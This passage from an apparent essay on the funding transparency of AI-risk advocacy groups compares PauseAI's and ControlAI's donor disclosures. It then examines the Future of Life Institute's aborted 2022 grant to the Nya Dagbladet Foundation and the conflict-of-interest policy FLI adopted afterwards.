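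PauseAI sends readers who ask about its funding to a page on "who donated how much money", the information that critics of the other three most often want. It spent less than $600,000 in three years, so disclosure cannot be very expensive. PauseAI's *Legal Information* also identifies the foundation behind the campaign, which has had Dutch charitable status since February 2024.

ControlAI prominently displays its supporters in Parliament on its home page but does not say who funds its work, though it may name donors elsewhere. A legislator invited to a briefing will probably look at the home page first. ControlAI has more reason than most groups to disclose its funders there, because it asks lawmakers to trust what it tells them in private meetings.

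Readers can sometimes fill gaps in a campaign's disclosures by checking what funders publish. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), published in May, announces a recommended grant of $200,000 to PauseAI's American sister organisation for raising public awareness and building community engagement. It shows that FLI has begun to support another campaign against building more powerful AI, which the tax returns then available would not have revealed. This method works only for funders who publish their grants and whom the reader thinks to check.

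### The Nya Dagbladet affair

In 2022, FLI nearly gave a grant to the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, which shares its name with a Swedish newspaper, for a media project related to FLI's goals. The grant could have damaged FLI's reputation, since Expo, a Swedish magazine that investigates the far right, later called the foundation pro-Nazi.

FLI gave its version in a statement that its president, Max Tegmark, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. FLI was "initially positive" about the proposal but decided to reject it in November 2022 after looking further into the applicant. It had already told the foundation of its decision when Expo sent questions on 15 December, and it told Expo the same day that it would not fund the project. Expo published its article on 13 January 2023. FLI says that it paid nothing and that no outsider influenced the decision.

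The statement omits the size of the grant and what FLI had promised while it still favoured the project, so readers cannot judge how close FLI came to paying the grant. Publishing FLI's letters to the foundation would have settled that.

At first FLI was defiant, saying it made "no apologies" for engaging with people across the political spectrum. It pointed out that the Swedish government had certified the foundation as charitable and had given the newspaper $30,000 in 2021. This was a weak defence, because a government office may check only whether an applicant meets the formal conditions for support, whereas FLI was choosing whom to back and could have read the newspaper. On 16 January Tegmark added that FLI found Nazi groups despicable and regretted not having understood the organisation's history sooner.

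Tegmark also had a family connection to the newspaper, because his brother had published articles in it. Tegmark wrote that it had never employed or paid his brother. FLI adopted a conflict-of-interest policy a year later. The policy's examples concern relatives who own or work for an organisation, so an unpaid contributor does not fit them. But the policy also covers the appearance of a conflict, so Tegmark would now have to tell the board about such a connection and let the others decide whether it mattered.

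Expo put Musk's name in its headline, which FLI called unfair because he has no part in its grant decisions. FLI had a point, since his one well-documented gift was seven years old by then. The headline also shows that a famous donor can still be linked to an organisation years after giving, even in matters he had nothing to do with.

Refusing certain donations does not help FLI choose whom to fund. A conflict-of-interest policy like its present one might have brought the brother's articles to the board's attention, but it would not have required anyone to look into the applicant's politics. FLI needed to investigate the applicant before encouraging it. Tegmark promised that FLI would improve its processes "to reduce the risk of anything like this ever happening again", but he did not specify any new checks in his statement.
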